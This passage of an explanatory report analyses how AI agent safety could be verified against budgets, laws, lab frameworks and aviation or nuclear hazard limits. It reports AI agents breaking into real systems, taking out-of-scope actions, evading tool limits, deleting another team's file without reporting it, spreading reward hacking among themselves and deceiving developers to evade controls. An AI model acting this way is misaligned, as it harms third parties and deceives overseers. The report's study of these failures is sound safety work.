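Ji and colleagues prove that the best policy for this problem almost surely stays within the budget. InferenceGuard only approximates that policy and can exceed the budget, because it chooses among the continuations it has sampled, which may all be bad. In their tests, with a budget of 10, it kept 91.04 per cent of answers within the budget for Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, and 100 per cent for Beaver-7B-v3, which has had it. An answer counts as safe whenever the cost model scores it as safe, even if a person would disagree.

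The Lagrangian methods in the comparison all exceeded the limit, and they were needlessly cautious with answers that were already safe. Another method, ARGS, often stayed within the budget by giving very short answers that were of little use. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the multiplier $\lambda$ in advance from a small set of examples. This improves the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, but the paper describes the version that guides each token as a heuristic with no exact guarantee. A fixed multiplier also cannot adjust to how much of its budget an answer has already used.

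### Estimating the chance of a bad state during a run

A running total can enforce a budget because cost builds up step by step, but an agent may reach a bad state without such a build-up, so a safeguard has to predict it. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this with a small Markov chain learned from records of earlier runs. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether a household robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of facts is a state, and the transition probabilities come from how often one state follows another in the records. The verification tool PRISM then computes, for each state, the probability of avoiding the bad state. ProbGuard can store these results before the run and look them up in less than 50 milliseconds for models of up to 32 states.

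If the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested both responses on simulated household tasks, with an agent based on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024:

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
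| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping at the strictest threshold prevents most unsafe runs but also most of the useful work. A warning preserves more of the work, but the agent still reaches an unsafe state in about one run in seven.

At a threshold of 0.3, the same method warned a driving system of violations up to 15.84 seconds in advance, with no false alarms. At 0.5 it raised false alarms in 75 per cent of safe cases, and at 0.7 in all of them. Some of the traffic rules had deadlines, such as moving off within ten seconds of a green light. For these, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues added a 100-step countdown to the state and treated running out of time as a bad state, which is state augmentation with a very small budget.

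These probabilities are too rough to certify a low risk. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each chain from 30 runs, but by their own analysis, they needed between 185 and 1,016 runs to estimate the probability to within 0.1 at 95 per cent confidence. Even an error of 0.1 is 100,000 times larger than a threshold of one in a million. The estimates are also valid only if the chosen facts contain everything relevant about the past. Like any estimates from sample runs, they do not cover the worst policy or an agent that has changed since the runs.

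### Spending limits and what agents do with them

An agent may overspend even when it is told its budget. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave agents tools with priced calls and told them after every call how much they had spent. Strong models still often exceeded their budgets by repeating failed calls. More advanced reasoning models kept to their budgets better, but were so cautious that they solved far fewer tasks than the budget allowed.

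Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, separated the effect of a cap from the effect of knowing about it. They ran coding agents 5,835 times on short program repairs. In the main experiment, the cap allowed about two attempts at each repair:

| Condition | Repairs solved | Tokens per solved repair |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| Cap, agent not told | 53.5% | 1,179 |
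| Cap, agent told | 57.9% | 1,053 |
| Cap, unrelated sentence added to prompt | 60.7% | 992 |

Telling the agent about the cap seemed to help compared with telling it nothing, but an irrelevant sentence of the same length helped at least as much. A countdown after each turn made no difference either. In Sauté RL, the remaining budget is useful because the agent learns from trial runs what to do when it is low, and these language models had no such training. Both were small open models, so stronger ones may make better use of the information. Nabi and colleagues add that agents might respond better to a limit on the number of actions, which they can count, than to one on tokens. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* takes that approach with a 2025 design that shows the agent how many calls to each tool it has used and how many remain.

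Larger models also misjudge how much of their budget they will use. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models at each step of a task how much more budget they would need, or whether the task had become impossible. All five were too optimistic. On runs that failed, they still predicted success more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget. Stopping a run as soon as the model called the task impossible saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens on failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These forecasts can reduce waste, but a cap requires an upper bound on cost that does not come from the agent's guess.

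Liu and colleagues use both a bound and a forecast. Their planner, INTENT, first checks that the remaining budget covers the price of the next call. It then simulates the rest of the agent's plan and forecasts the total cost, dividing each call's price by its estimated chance of success to allow for retries. If a search costs 2 dollars and works half the time, and a report costs 5 dollars and always works, the forecast is 2/0.5 + 5 = 9 dollars. With 8 dollars left, the planner rejects the search and shows the agent why, so that the agent can look for a cheaper plan. A setting scales the forecast up or down. At 0.8, the forecast would be 7.20 dollars and the search would go ahead. If the forecast is wrong, the agent may waste money or give up too soon, but it cannot overspend, because the first check applies to every call and the prices are known in advance.

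## What laws, laboratory frameworks and hazard standards count as catastrophe

AI laws and company policies mostly define catastrophe by the harm a single incident causes or by what a model can do, and almost none sets an acceptable probability. A verifier checking an agent against one of these texts would need to know which states are bad, what counts as cost, where the threshold lies, what period it covers and how high a probability is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear regulators specify nearly all of this for their own fields, where engineers have detailed models of the aircraft or reactor.

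### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. The copy of the law in a public database, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, "arising from a single incident". In that incident, the model must also do at least one of the following:

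- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Let $D$ be the number of people killed or seriously injured in the incident, $M$ the property damage in dollars, and $G$ the event that the model does something on this list. The catastrophe is then an incident in which

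$$G \text{ occurs and } (D > 50 \text{ or } M > 10^9).$$

This combines both definitions of catastrophe. A yes-or-no variable in the state can record $G$, while $D$ and $M$ are accumulated costs with separate budgets. An incident with 50 deaths and 999 million dollars of damage stays within both budgets, but one with 51 serious injuries does not. A fall in share prices doesn't count as damage.

The definition gives no numerical probability or time span. "Foreseeable and material" might mean one in ten or one in a million. The time span matters as much, because a risk of one in 10,000 a year is about one in 3.7 million a day and one in 1,000 over ten years.

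The threshold applies to one incident at a time, so a verifier would reset each counter to zero when an incident begins. It would track no more totals than for an ordinary budget, unless incidents overlap and each needs its own counters. Deciding where an incident ends is harder, because SB 53 does not define this. Suppose an agent uses the same software flaw to break into 20 companies and causes 80 million dollars of damage at each. The total of 1.6 billion dollars exceeds the threshold if the break-ins count as one incident, but each break-in is far below it if they count separately.

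An earlier draft covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. This broader wording would have made it easier to add the break-ins together. The draft also set the threshold for deaths and serious injuries at 100 people instead of 50.

SB 53 also requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. Two are closer to bad states, because one injury is enough. These are loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that training sets), when either causes death or bodily injury. The third is any harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, so the thresholds of 50 people and a billion dollars apply again. The fourth, deception, is harder to express as a state. A developer must report a model that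 deceives it to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". To recognise that state, a verifier would first have to calculate the probability of catastrophe with and without the deception.

The law requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It does not make it an offence for a model to cross the 50-person threshold. Developers choose their own thresholds for deciding when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies check their claims.

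That may change, because in November 2026 California's government recommended that the state set baseline safety standards itself (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). It also proposed a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which it describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. A ban would be a rule about a bad state and wouldn't require counting deaths or dollars. A cap could instead limit how much recursive self-improvement a company does, which would be a budget.

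New York and Illinois have copied the California definition. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same numbers and the same "single incident" wording, but requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to New York's published statutes (2026), and the Illinois law takes effect on the same day. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two and notes that the law adds yearly independent audits from 2028. The auditors will check compliance with the law, which does not require anyone to calculate a probability.

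An earlier version of the New York bill came closer to setting a probability threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that the bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. If "probable" means more likely than not, the threshold is one half, far higher than an aviation regulator would accept.

### Blanks in the European code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can meet many of these duties by following the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the changes mainly concerned deadlines and supervision, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

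The code names four risks that every signatory must assess, which are loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Loss of control is the closest to the bad-state definition, since it means humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The other three depend on what people do with the model's help.

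For each risk, the company must estimate "the probability and severity of harm". One suggested format is a matrix of "X-Y%" against "X-Y EUR damage". A matrix filled in for several sizes of damage would roughly describe the tail of the cost distribution, but the company supplies all the numbers. It may instead use words such as "unlikely" and "high".

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the company has to define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, and add a safety margin. The tiers may also include risk estimates, but don't have to. A company can therefore estimate the probability of a billion euros of damage and still base its decision on a test of how well the model can hack.

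The European Commission is more specific about what companies must report after something goes wrong. Companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. A single death is enough to trigger the duty, without any running total. A company may describe several similar incidents in one report, but doing so does not combine their harms toward any threshold.

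### Size of harm and level of capability

Company frameworks set thresholds for both harm, measured in deaths or money lost, and capability, meaning what a model can do. The two are easy to confuse, but a model can cross a capability threshold without hurting anyone.

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices meet the California and EU rules. The framework's definition of systemic risk includes the risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in property damage. The California definition also counts serious injuries. An attack that kills ten people and seriously injures 200 is therefore over California's threshold but below OpenAI's figure, which OpenAI presents as an example rather than a complete definition.

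The framework sorts models into capability tiers. For cyberattacks, a model reaches the top tier if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the middle tier if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI considers the "scale and probability of harm" when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, but publishes no figure for an acceptable probability.

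In a decision process, a model can be said to have a capability if at least one policy, chosen with suitable prompts and tools, reaches the state "task completed" with high probability. Testers try only some of the possible prompts and tools, so a test gives a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI treats its results as lower bounds, and has sometimes classed a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had reached it. But even an exact measurement of capability would not give the probability of catastrophe. A model that can break into a power station might never do so, and a less capable agent with access to a hospital's systems could still harm more than 50 people.

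OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company still calls the foundation of its approach, sets a much higher threshold for harm, defining "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The definition doesn't limit the harm to a single incident or set a period for counting it. Like the newer framework, it uses capability thresholds to decide which safeguards a model needs.

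Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, sets no general numerical threshold for harm. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence. Anthropic covers SB 53's numerical thresholds in a separate document. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, the policy describes the harm of concern as events at least as bad as COVID-19. A verifier could convert that comparison into a number of deaths, which the policy does not give.

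Its capability thresholds are more detailed. One is met if a model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly involve automated research. A company can at least try to measure a model's skill and the pace of research before anybody is harmed.

Anthropic also recommends that every developer of frontier models make a strong argument that its models won't carry out sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". This defines a bad state by the probability of a later catastrophe. In the earlier example of credentials in a log file, the agent's chance of causing a leak was 2 per cent in "work" and 22 per cent in "unsafe". A rule against substantially higher odds alone would forbid the agent from entering "unsafe", even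 though nothing has leaked yet. Adding "irreversibly" would exclude "unsafe" from the rule, because the agent can return to "work". To apply the full rule, the verifier would have to solve the equations for the later catastrophe first, then mark the states from which the odds stay high.

The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) uses "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Several levels refer to the additional harm expected from a model's help, for example in cyberattacks, so formally they concern a change in average cost. The framework does not define "severe" by a number of deaths or dollars.

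### Proofs relative to a model of the world

Some researchers want to replace these judgements with proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers build systems with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

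The maintenance agent's certificate was a small example of this. The table of transition probabilities was the world model, "leak the credentials with probability at most 2 per cent" was the specification, and a regulator could check the proof with three lines of arithmetic. The European code lists such techniques among its examples of safety measures and describes them with the phrase "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", which is nearly the same wording as in the 2024 paper.

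In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple. Its goal was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that uses world models and proofs to reduce the risks from other AI agents. The agency said it wanted to give AI the kind of quantitative guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

The natural guarantee in both proposals, when the world is uncertain, is a bound on the probability of breaking the specification. The guarantee accounts for the amount of harm only if someone writes an amount into the specification, and neither proposal settles on a number. Both "the agent never releases a pathogen" and "the agent causes at most 50 deaths" could be specifications, but the second needs a running total of deaths and a world model that predicts them.

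The first rule is therefore easier to check, but it can be much stricter or looser than intended. Forbidding any release would treat a harmless sample like a deadly virus, while forbidding only the release of known deadly viruses would miss a new one. Counting deaths avoids this problem, but the world model has to include how diseases spread and how people respond.

### Aircraft, reactors and accident curves

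Aviation regulators define a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency on large aeroplanes limits the average probability of each such condition to about $10^{-9}$ per flight hour, and US guidance has the same limit. Formally, this rule defines catastrophe as reaching a bad state and limits the probability of reaching it over a given time. The limit is the same whether the aircraft carries 50 people or 500.

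The European guidance explains where the figure comes from. Historically there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these were due to failures of the aircraft's systems. The regulators wanted new designs to be no worse, which gave a limit of $10^{-7}$ per hour for all system failures together. They then assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the limit equally among them:

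$$\frac{10^{-6}\times 0.1}{100}=10^{-9}.$$

This works even if the failures are related, because the probability that at least one of them happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. An AI regulator could similarly divide an overall limit among weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, provided the list of dangers was complete.

The guidance sets looser limits for less severe failures: about $10^{-7}$ per flight hour for a "hazardous" failure condition, which may kill a small number of people, and $10^{-5}$ for a "major" one. Together, the three limits resemble a cost tail with three steps.

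Manufacturers could not confirm the strictest limit by test flights, because 95 per cent confidence would require three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years to fly that many hours, so engineers calculate the probability from the failure rates of components and the ways in which failures combine. They don't do this for software errors, because a programming mistake doesn't have a failure rate as a worn bearing does. Regulators instead require a more rigorous development process for software whose errors could be more serious. Aviation has the best-known numerical limit but doesn't apply it directly to software, which is a reason for caution in applying it to AI agents.

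Nuclear regulators also use a bad state. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a benchmark for core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and is severely damaged, of one event in 10,000 years of operating a reactor. For a large early release of radioactive material, the benchmark is one in 100,000 reactor-years. Engineers calculate these frequencies with event trees, which start from a fault and follow the ways in which safety systems might respond. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant loses outside power 0.03 times a year, its backup generators then fail with probability 0.002, and operators fail to restore power in time with probability 0.1. This route leads to core damage with a frequency of

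$$0.03\times0.002\times0.1=6\times10^{-6}\text{ per year},$$

and the analyst adds the frequencies of all the other routes. An event tree is a Markov chain without loops. Its answer counts every damaged core equally, whether the radiation stays inside the building or reaches a city. A separate analysis has to estimate the release and the deaths.

Other hazard standards deal with deaths directly. An F-N curve plots the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least $N$ people. If accidents happen $\lambda$ times a year on average and $D$ is the number of deaths in an accident, then

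$$F(N)=\lambda\cdot\Pr(D\ge N).$$

Apart from the factor $\lambda$, this is a cost tail for one accident. Adding up $F(N)$ for $N = 1, 2, 3$ and so on gives the expected number of deaths a year, since an accident that kills three people counts once at each of the first three values. Unlike this average, the curve distinguishes one accident with 100 deaths from 100 accidents with one death each.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive gave a point on such a curve in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It regards the risk from an industrial installation as intolerable if a single accident there could kill 50 or more people more often than once in 5,000 years. If a plant has an accident once in 1,000 years on average, and one accident in ten kills at least 50 people, accidents that deadly happen once in 10,000 years on average, which is below the limit. California's threshold for AI is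 almost the same number of deaths and also applies to a single event, but the British criterion includes a frequency, so an engineer can check a chemical plant against it.

A Dutch guideline for industrial sites limits accidents that kill at least $N$ people to a frequency of $10^{-3}/N^2$ a year, for $N$ of ten or more. It allows ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years and 100 or more once in ten million years, so an accident ten times as large must be 100 times as rare. Neither criterion adds up deaths from separate accidents. If a site had 30 accidents that killed 40 people each, they would add nothing to its frequency curve at $N = 50$, although they would break the Dutch limit for smaller accidents.

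### Small numbers and missing models

The size of the numbers would not prevent a verifier from calculating the California cost tail. A limit of 50 people needs only 51 running totals. A billion dollars is 100 billion cents, but if the verifier rounds every cost up to a whole million dollars, the limit is 1,000 units. For an incident with at most ten costly steps, this adds less than 10 million dollars, or 1 per cent of the threshold. One more variable records whether the model has done something on the law's list. For an agent with 1,000 states, the augmented model then has about

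$$1{,}000\times51\times1{,}001\times2\approx10^8$$

states, roughly the size of the largest models in the solver tests described earlier. PP-hardness is therefore no obstacle, and the exact tail of the rounded cost is tractable in principle, even if the agent can choose its actions.

The verifier would still need to know the transition probabilities, such as the chance that a person with expert help from a model finishes a weapon, that the weapon harms a given number of people, or that an attack on one hospital spreads to another. An engineer can list the valves and pumps in a reactor and draw on decades of failure records, but nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose model with millions of users. Companies can't calculate these probabilities, so they use capability thresholds to make decisions based on tests they can run, although the connection between the test results and the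 harm is uncertain.

It would be easy to add a numerical probability threshold to any of the AI texts. But without a world model, a company could support its estimate only with expert judgement, and two companies' estimates for the same agent might differ by a factor of a thousand. A rule about narrower events, such as whether an agent can gain access to its own weights, needs a much smaller model and is a more realistic candidate for exact verification.

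The texts and standards compare as follows:

| Text | Form | Unit of harm or capability | Acceptable probability or frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law | Cost tail for one incident, combined with listed conduct | People killed or seriously injured, dollars | "Foreseeable and material", no number |
| European Commission code | Capability tiers, with estimates of probability and severity | Chosen by the company | Chosen by the company |
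| OpenAI, governance framework | Cost tail for one incident, and capability tiers | Deaths, dollars, tasks a model can do | None given |
| OpenAI, preparedness framework | Size of harm, and capability thresholds | Deaths or grave injuries, dollars, tasks a model can do | None given |
| Anthropic | Capability thresholds | Tasks a model can do, speed of research | None given |
| Google DeepMind | Capability levels, some linked to expected harm | Tasks a model can do, "severe" harm | None given |
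| Guaranteed safe AI and Safeguarded AI | Bound on the probability of breaking a specification | Depends on the specification | Left to the user |
| Large aeroplanes | Bad state | Catastrophic failure condition | $10^{-9}$ per flight hour for each condition |
| US nuclear reactors | Bad state | Core damage | $10^{-4}$ per reactor-year |
| UK industrial sites | Cost tail for one accident | 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 per year |
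| Dutch industrial sites | Cost tail for one accident | $N$ or more deaths, from ten upwards | $10^{-3}/N^2$ per year |

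## Harm spread over many runs and copies of an agent

Most of the probabilities calculated so far are for a single run, but a company may run the same agent thousands of times a day. Limiting the probability of a bad state in each run also limits the average number of failures across all runs. This limit is much less informative about the chance of many failures at once, which is what matters if harm adds up.

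### Ten thousand runs a day

Suppose a company runs its agent 10,000 times a day and each run fails with probability 1 in 10,000, so there is one failure a day on average. If the runs are independent, the probability of at least one failure in a day is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.63.$$

The probability of 100 or more failures in a day is below $10^{-158}$, so the company can ignore it.

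Now suppose that all failures have a single cause, such as a faulty update, which makes every run fail on 1 day in 10,000. Each run still fails with probability 1 in 10,000. The company typically sees no failures for decades and then has 10,000 in one day. The table adds two more patterns in which each run has the same failure probability:

| Pattern of failures | At least one failure in a day | 100 or more failures in a day |
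|---|---|---|
| Runs fail independently | 63% | below $10^{-158}$ |
| One run, chosen at random, fails every day | 100% | 0 |
| 100 runs, chosen at random, fail on 1 day in 100 | 1% | 1% |
| All runs fail on 1 day in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Whatever the pattern of failures, if $n$ runs each fail with probability $p$, the average number of failures is exactly $np$, and the probability of at least one failure is at most $np$. This upper limit on the probability is called the union bound, and aviation regulators rely on it when they divide a limit among possible failures. Here $np$ is 1, so the union bound is useless, but for 100 runs a day it would guarantee that failures occur on at most 1 per cent of days.

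By Markov's inequality, the chance of $k$ or more failures is at most $np/k$, which is 1 per cent for $k = 100$. The third pattern reaches that limit exactly, so the per-run probability alone cannot give a better bound. To keep days with 100 or more failures to at most one in a million, whatever the pattern, the company would need a failure probability of 1 in 100 million per run.

If any single failure counts as a catastrophe, the company is better off when failures happen together, because the failures then fall on far fewer days. But if only a large total cost counts, the company is usually better off when failures are independent.

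Even a weak connection between runs matters. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the failures of any two runs, the variance of the daily number of failures is

$$np(1-p)\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr).$$

A correlation of 0.01 between runs multiplies the variance by 101 and raises the standard deviation from 1 failure to 10. Cantelli's inequality then limits the chance of 100 or more failures to about 1 in 100, compared with about 1 in 9,800 for independent runs.

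### Why copies fail together

Copies of a model have the same weights, and often the same instructions and tools. A misleading web page that tricks one copy will probably trick many others. The copies may act differently because they sample their words at random, but a shared flaw can make all of them more likely to fail.

This also undermines testing. In the example of the faulty update, a verifier who tests on a normal day can complete 3 million runs without a failure. The usual formula for independent runs would put the failure rate at no more than 1 in a million, with 95 per cent confidence, although the true long-run rate is 1 in 10,000. All 3 million runs test the same version on the same day, so they count as only one observation of whether an update is faulty. To show by observation alone that faulty days are rarer than 1 in 10,000, the verifier would need about 30,000 days without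 one, or 82 years.

Real incidents also cluster. Anthropic had reported three cases in which its models broke into other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search of about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. The total was four incidents, including one found shortly before this search, and all four occurred in cybersecurity tests built by the same partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The average of about one incident per 120 million transcripts greatly understates the risk in the misconfigured tests and is of little use for estimating the risk elsewhere.

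The rate was much higher under other conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave the model Claude Mythos 5 internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people or organisations. The two investigations used different criteria, so their rates are not directly comparable, but the results suggest that a failure rate measured under one set of conditions may be useless under another.

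Anthropic notes that each of its own four incidents involved a single copy that never tried to coordinate with other agents. A shared cause was enough to produce all four. Agents that can see one another's work can also fail together by picking up bad behaviour from each other. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even after seeing an AI reviewer reject a cheat, 34 per cent of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

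These results show a limit of the union bound. The bound holds for any dependence between failures, but $p$ must be the probability that an agent fails while working among the others. A verifier who measures $p$ by testing each agent alone may get a figure that is far too low, which makes $np$ too low as well.

If the verifier can list the possible shared causes, the tail of the total is still computable. Once the cause $z$ is fixed, the runs may be treated as independent, so

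$$\Pr(\text{total} > B)=\sum_z \Pr(z)\,\Pr(\text{total} > B \mid z).$$

For each cause, the verifier can add the runs one at a time and keep a running total, as in state augmentation. With 10,000 runs and a budget of 1,000 units, this requires computing about 10 million values.

Agents that influence one another are much harder to model, because the verifier has to track them together. Ten thousand copies of the four-state maintenance agent have $4^{10000}$ joint states. If the copies are interchangeable, the verifier needs to track only how many are in each state, but there are still about 167 billion combinations. In a network like Vaid's, the copies are not interchangeable, because their behaviour depends on their neighbours.

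A model's flaws may also appear everywhere or only in certain situations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses these cases separately, as "pervasive" and "context-dependent" misalignment. It rates it very unlikely that the company has failed to notice severe pervasive misalignment. It rates catastrophic harm from unknown misalignment as "likely" to be mitigated if the misalignment depends on context, but only "somewhat likely" if it is pervasive.

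### What published failure rates measure

Some of the best current figures on misbehaviour per run come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward hacking rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the highest rate, 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and says that the test covers 11 environments and repeats each variant five times.

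If a company's tasks resembled the test scenarios, an agent that cheats in 0.8 per cent of runs would cheat 80 times a day on average over 10,000 daily runs, whether or not the runs were independent. But an agent that cheats in 20 per cent of runs in one of the 25 scenarios, and never in the others, also averages 0.8 per cent. If a company used that agent only for work like that one scenario, 10,000 runs a day would produce 2,000 cheats on average.

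The rate of cheating can vary widely between tasks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts at one set of tasks. The measured rate also depends on how cheating is detected. AISI uses a language model to review each run in its own evaluations for cheating, and treats the rates as lower bounds because the reviewer may miss cases.

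A cheating rate also does not measure the cost of each cheat. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it. The other team might lose a few minutes or a week, depending on how long the file takes to rebuild. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that cheating could do more damage as models become more capable, even if the rate stays the same. The average total cost is the number of runs times the failure rate times the average cost of a failure, and the published rates give only the failure rate.

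Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives examples from real websites, some run by US government agencies. The company groups them into four categories: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, getting past a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. It judges that the cases identified so far had "minimal real-world impact".

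That judgement covers the harm from each known case separately. It doesn't give the chance of such an action per run, and it can't include cases that nobody has found. Copies of an agent may also fail together, because if one finds a way round a tool's limits, others with the same tool and limits could find it too.

Users' reports add some information about severity. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, which a language model has sorted by harm:

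| Severity | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible: no real damage | 1,468 | 40.7% |
| Minor: recoverable loss | 1,373 | 38.1% |
| Significant: real cost to recover | 618 | 17.1% |
| Severe: irreversible or critical harm | 121 | 3.4% |
| Unrated | 27 | 0.7% |

The project has not verified the reports, and nobody knows how many runs they are drawn from. The severity categories also have no dollar values assigned to them. If a minor incident cost 100 dollars, a significant one 5,000 and a severe one a million, severe incidents would account for 97 per cent of the total cost. If a severe incident cost only 20,000 dollars, they would account for 43 per cent. We therefore can't tell from the existing data whether most of the harm comes from a few terrible runs or from many mildly bad ones.

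### One large shock or many small ones

Reliability theory, which engineers use to predict when equipment will break, has separate models for these two kinds of failure. In an extreme shock model, a system fails at the first shock larger than some limit $h$, as a fuse blows in a power surge. In a cumulative shock model, it fails when the sum of all shocks passes a limit $B$, as a tyre wears out. The first model corresponds to reaching a bad state, and the second to exceeding a budget.

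For $n$ independent shocks with the same distribution, the probability of failure under the extreme shock model is

$$1-\Pr(X\le h)^n,$$

where $X$ is the size of a shock. An engineer needs only one fact about the shocks, which is how often they exceed $h$. The cumulative model requires the whole distribution, because shocks far below $h$ can still add up to $B$. Engineers also combine the two models for equipment that can fail either way. A company could do the same by forbidding any single loss above 50,000 dollars and any total above 100,000.

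*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws a similar distinction between threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The danger in the "decisive" hypothesis is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by an AI system far more capable than people. In the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further event, perhaps a modest one, causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which emissions that each seem minor add up to a significant total.

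Kasirzadeh illustrates how such a collapse might happen with an imagined world in 2040. Personalised propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, surveillance has spread to democracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs. Each problem makes the others worse. As a thought experiment, the scenario can show that the accumulative hypothesis is coherent, but not how likely it is. Kasirzadeh also doesn't specify where the critical thresholds lie, which a verifier would need to know to check whether an agent stays within budget.

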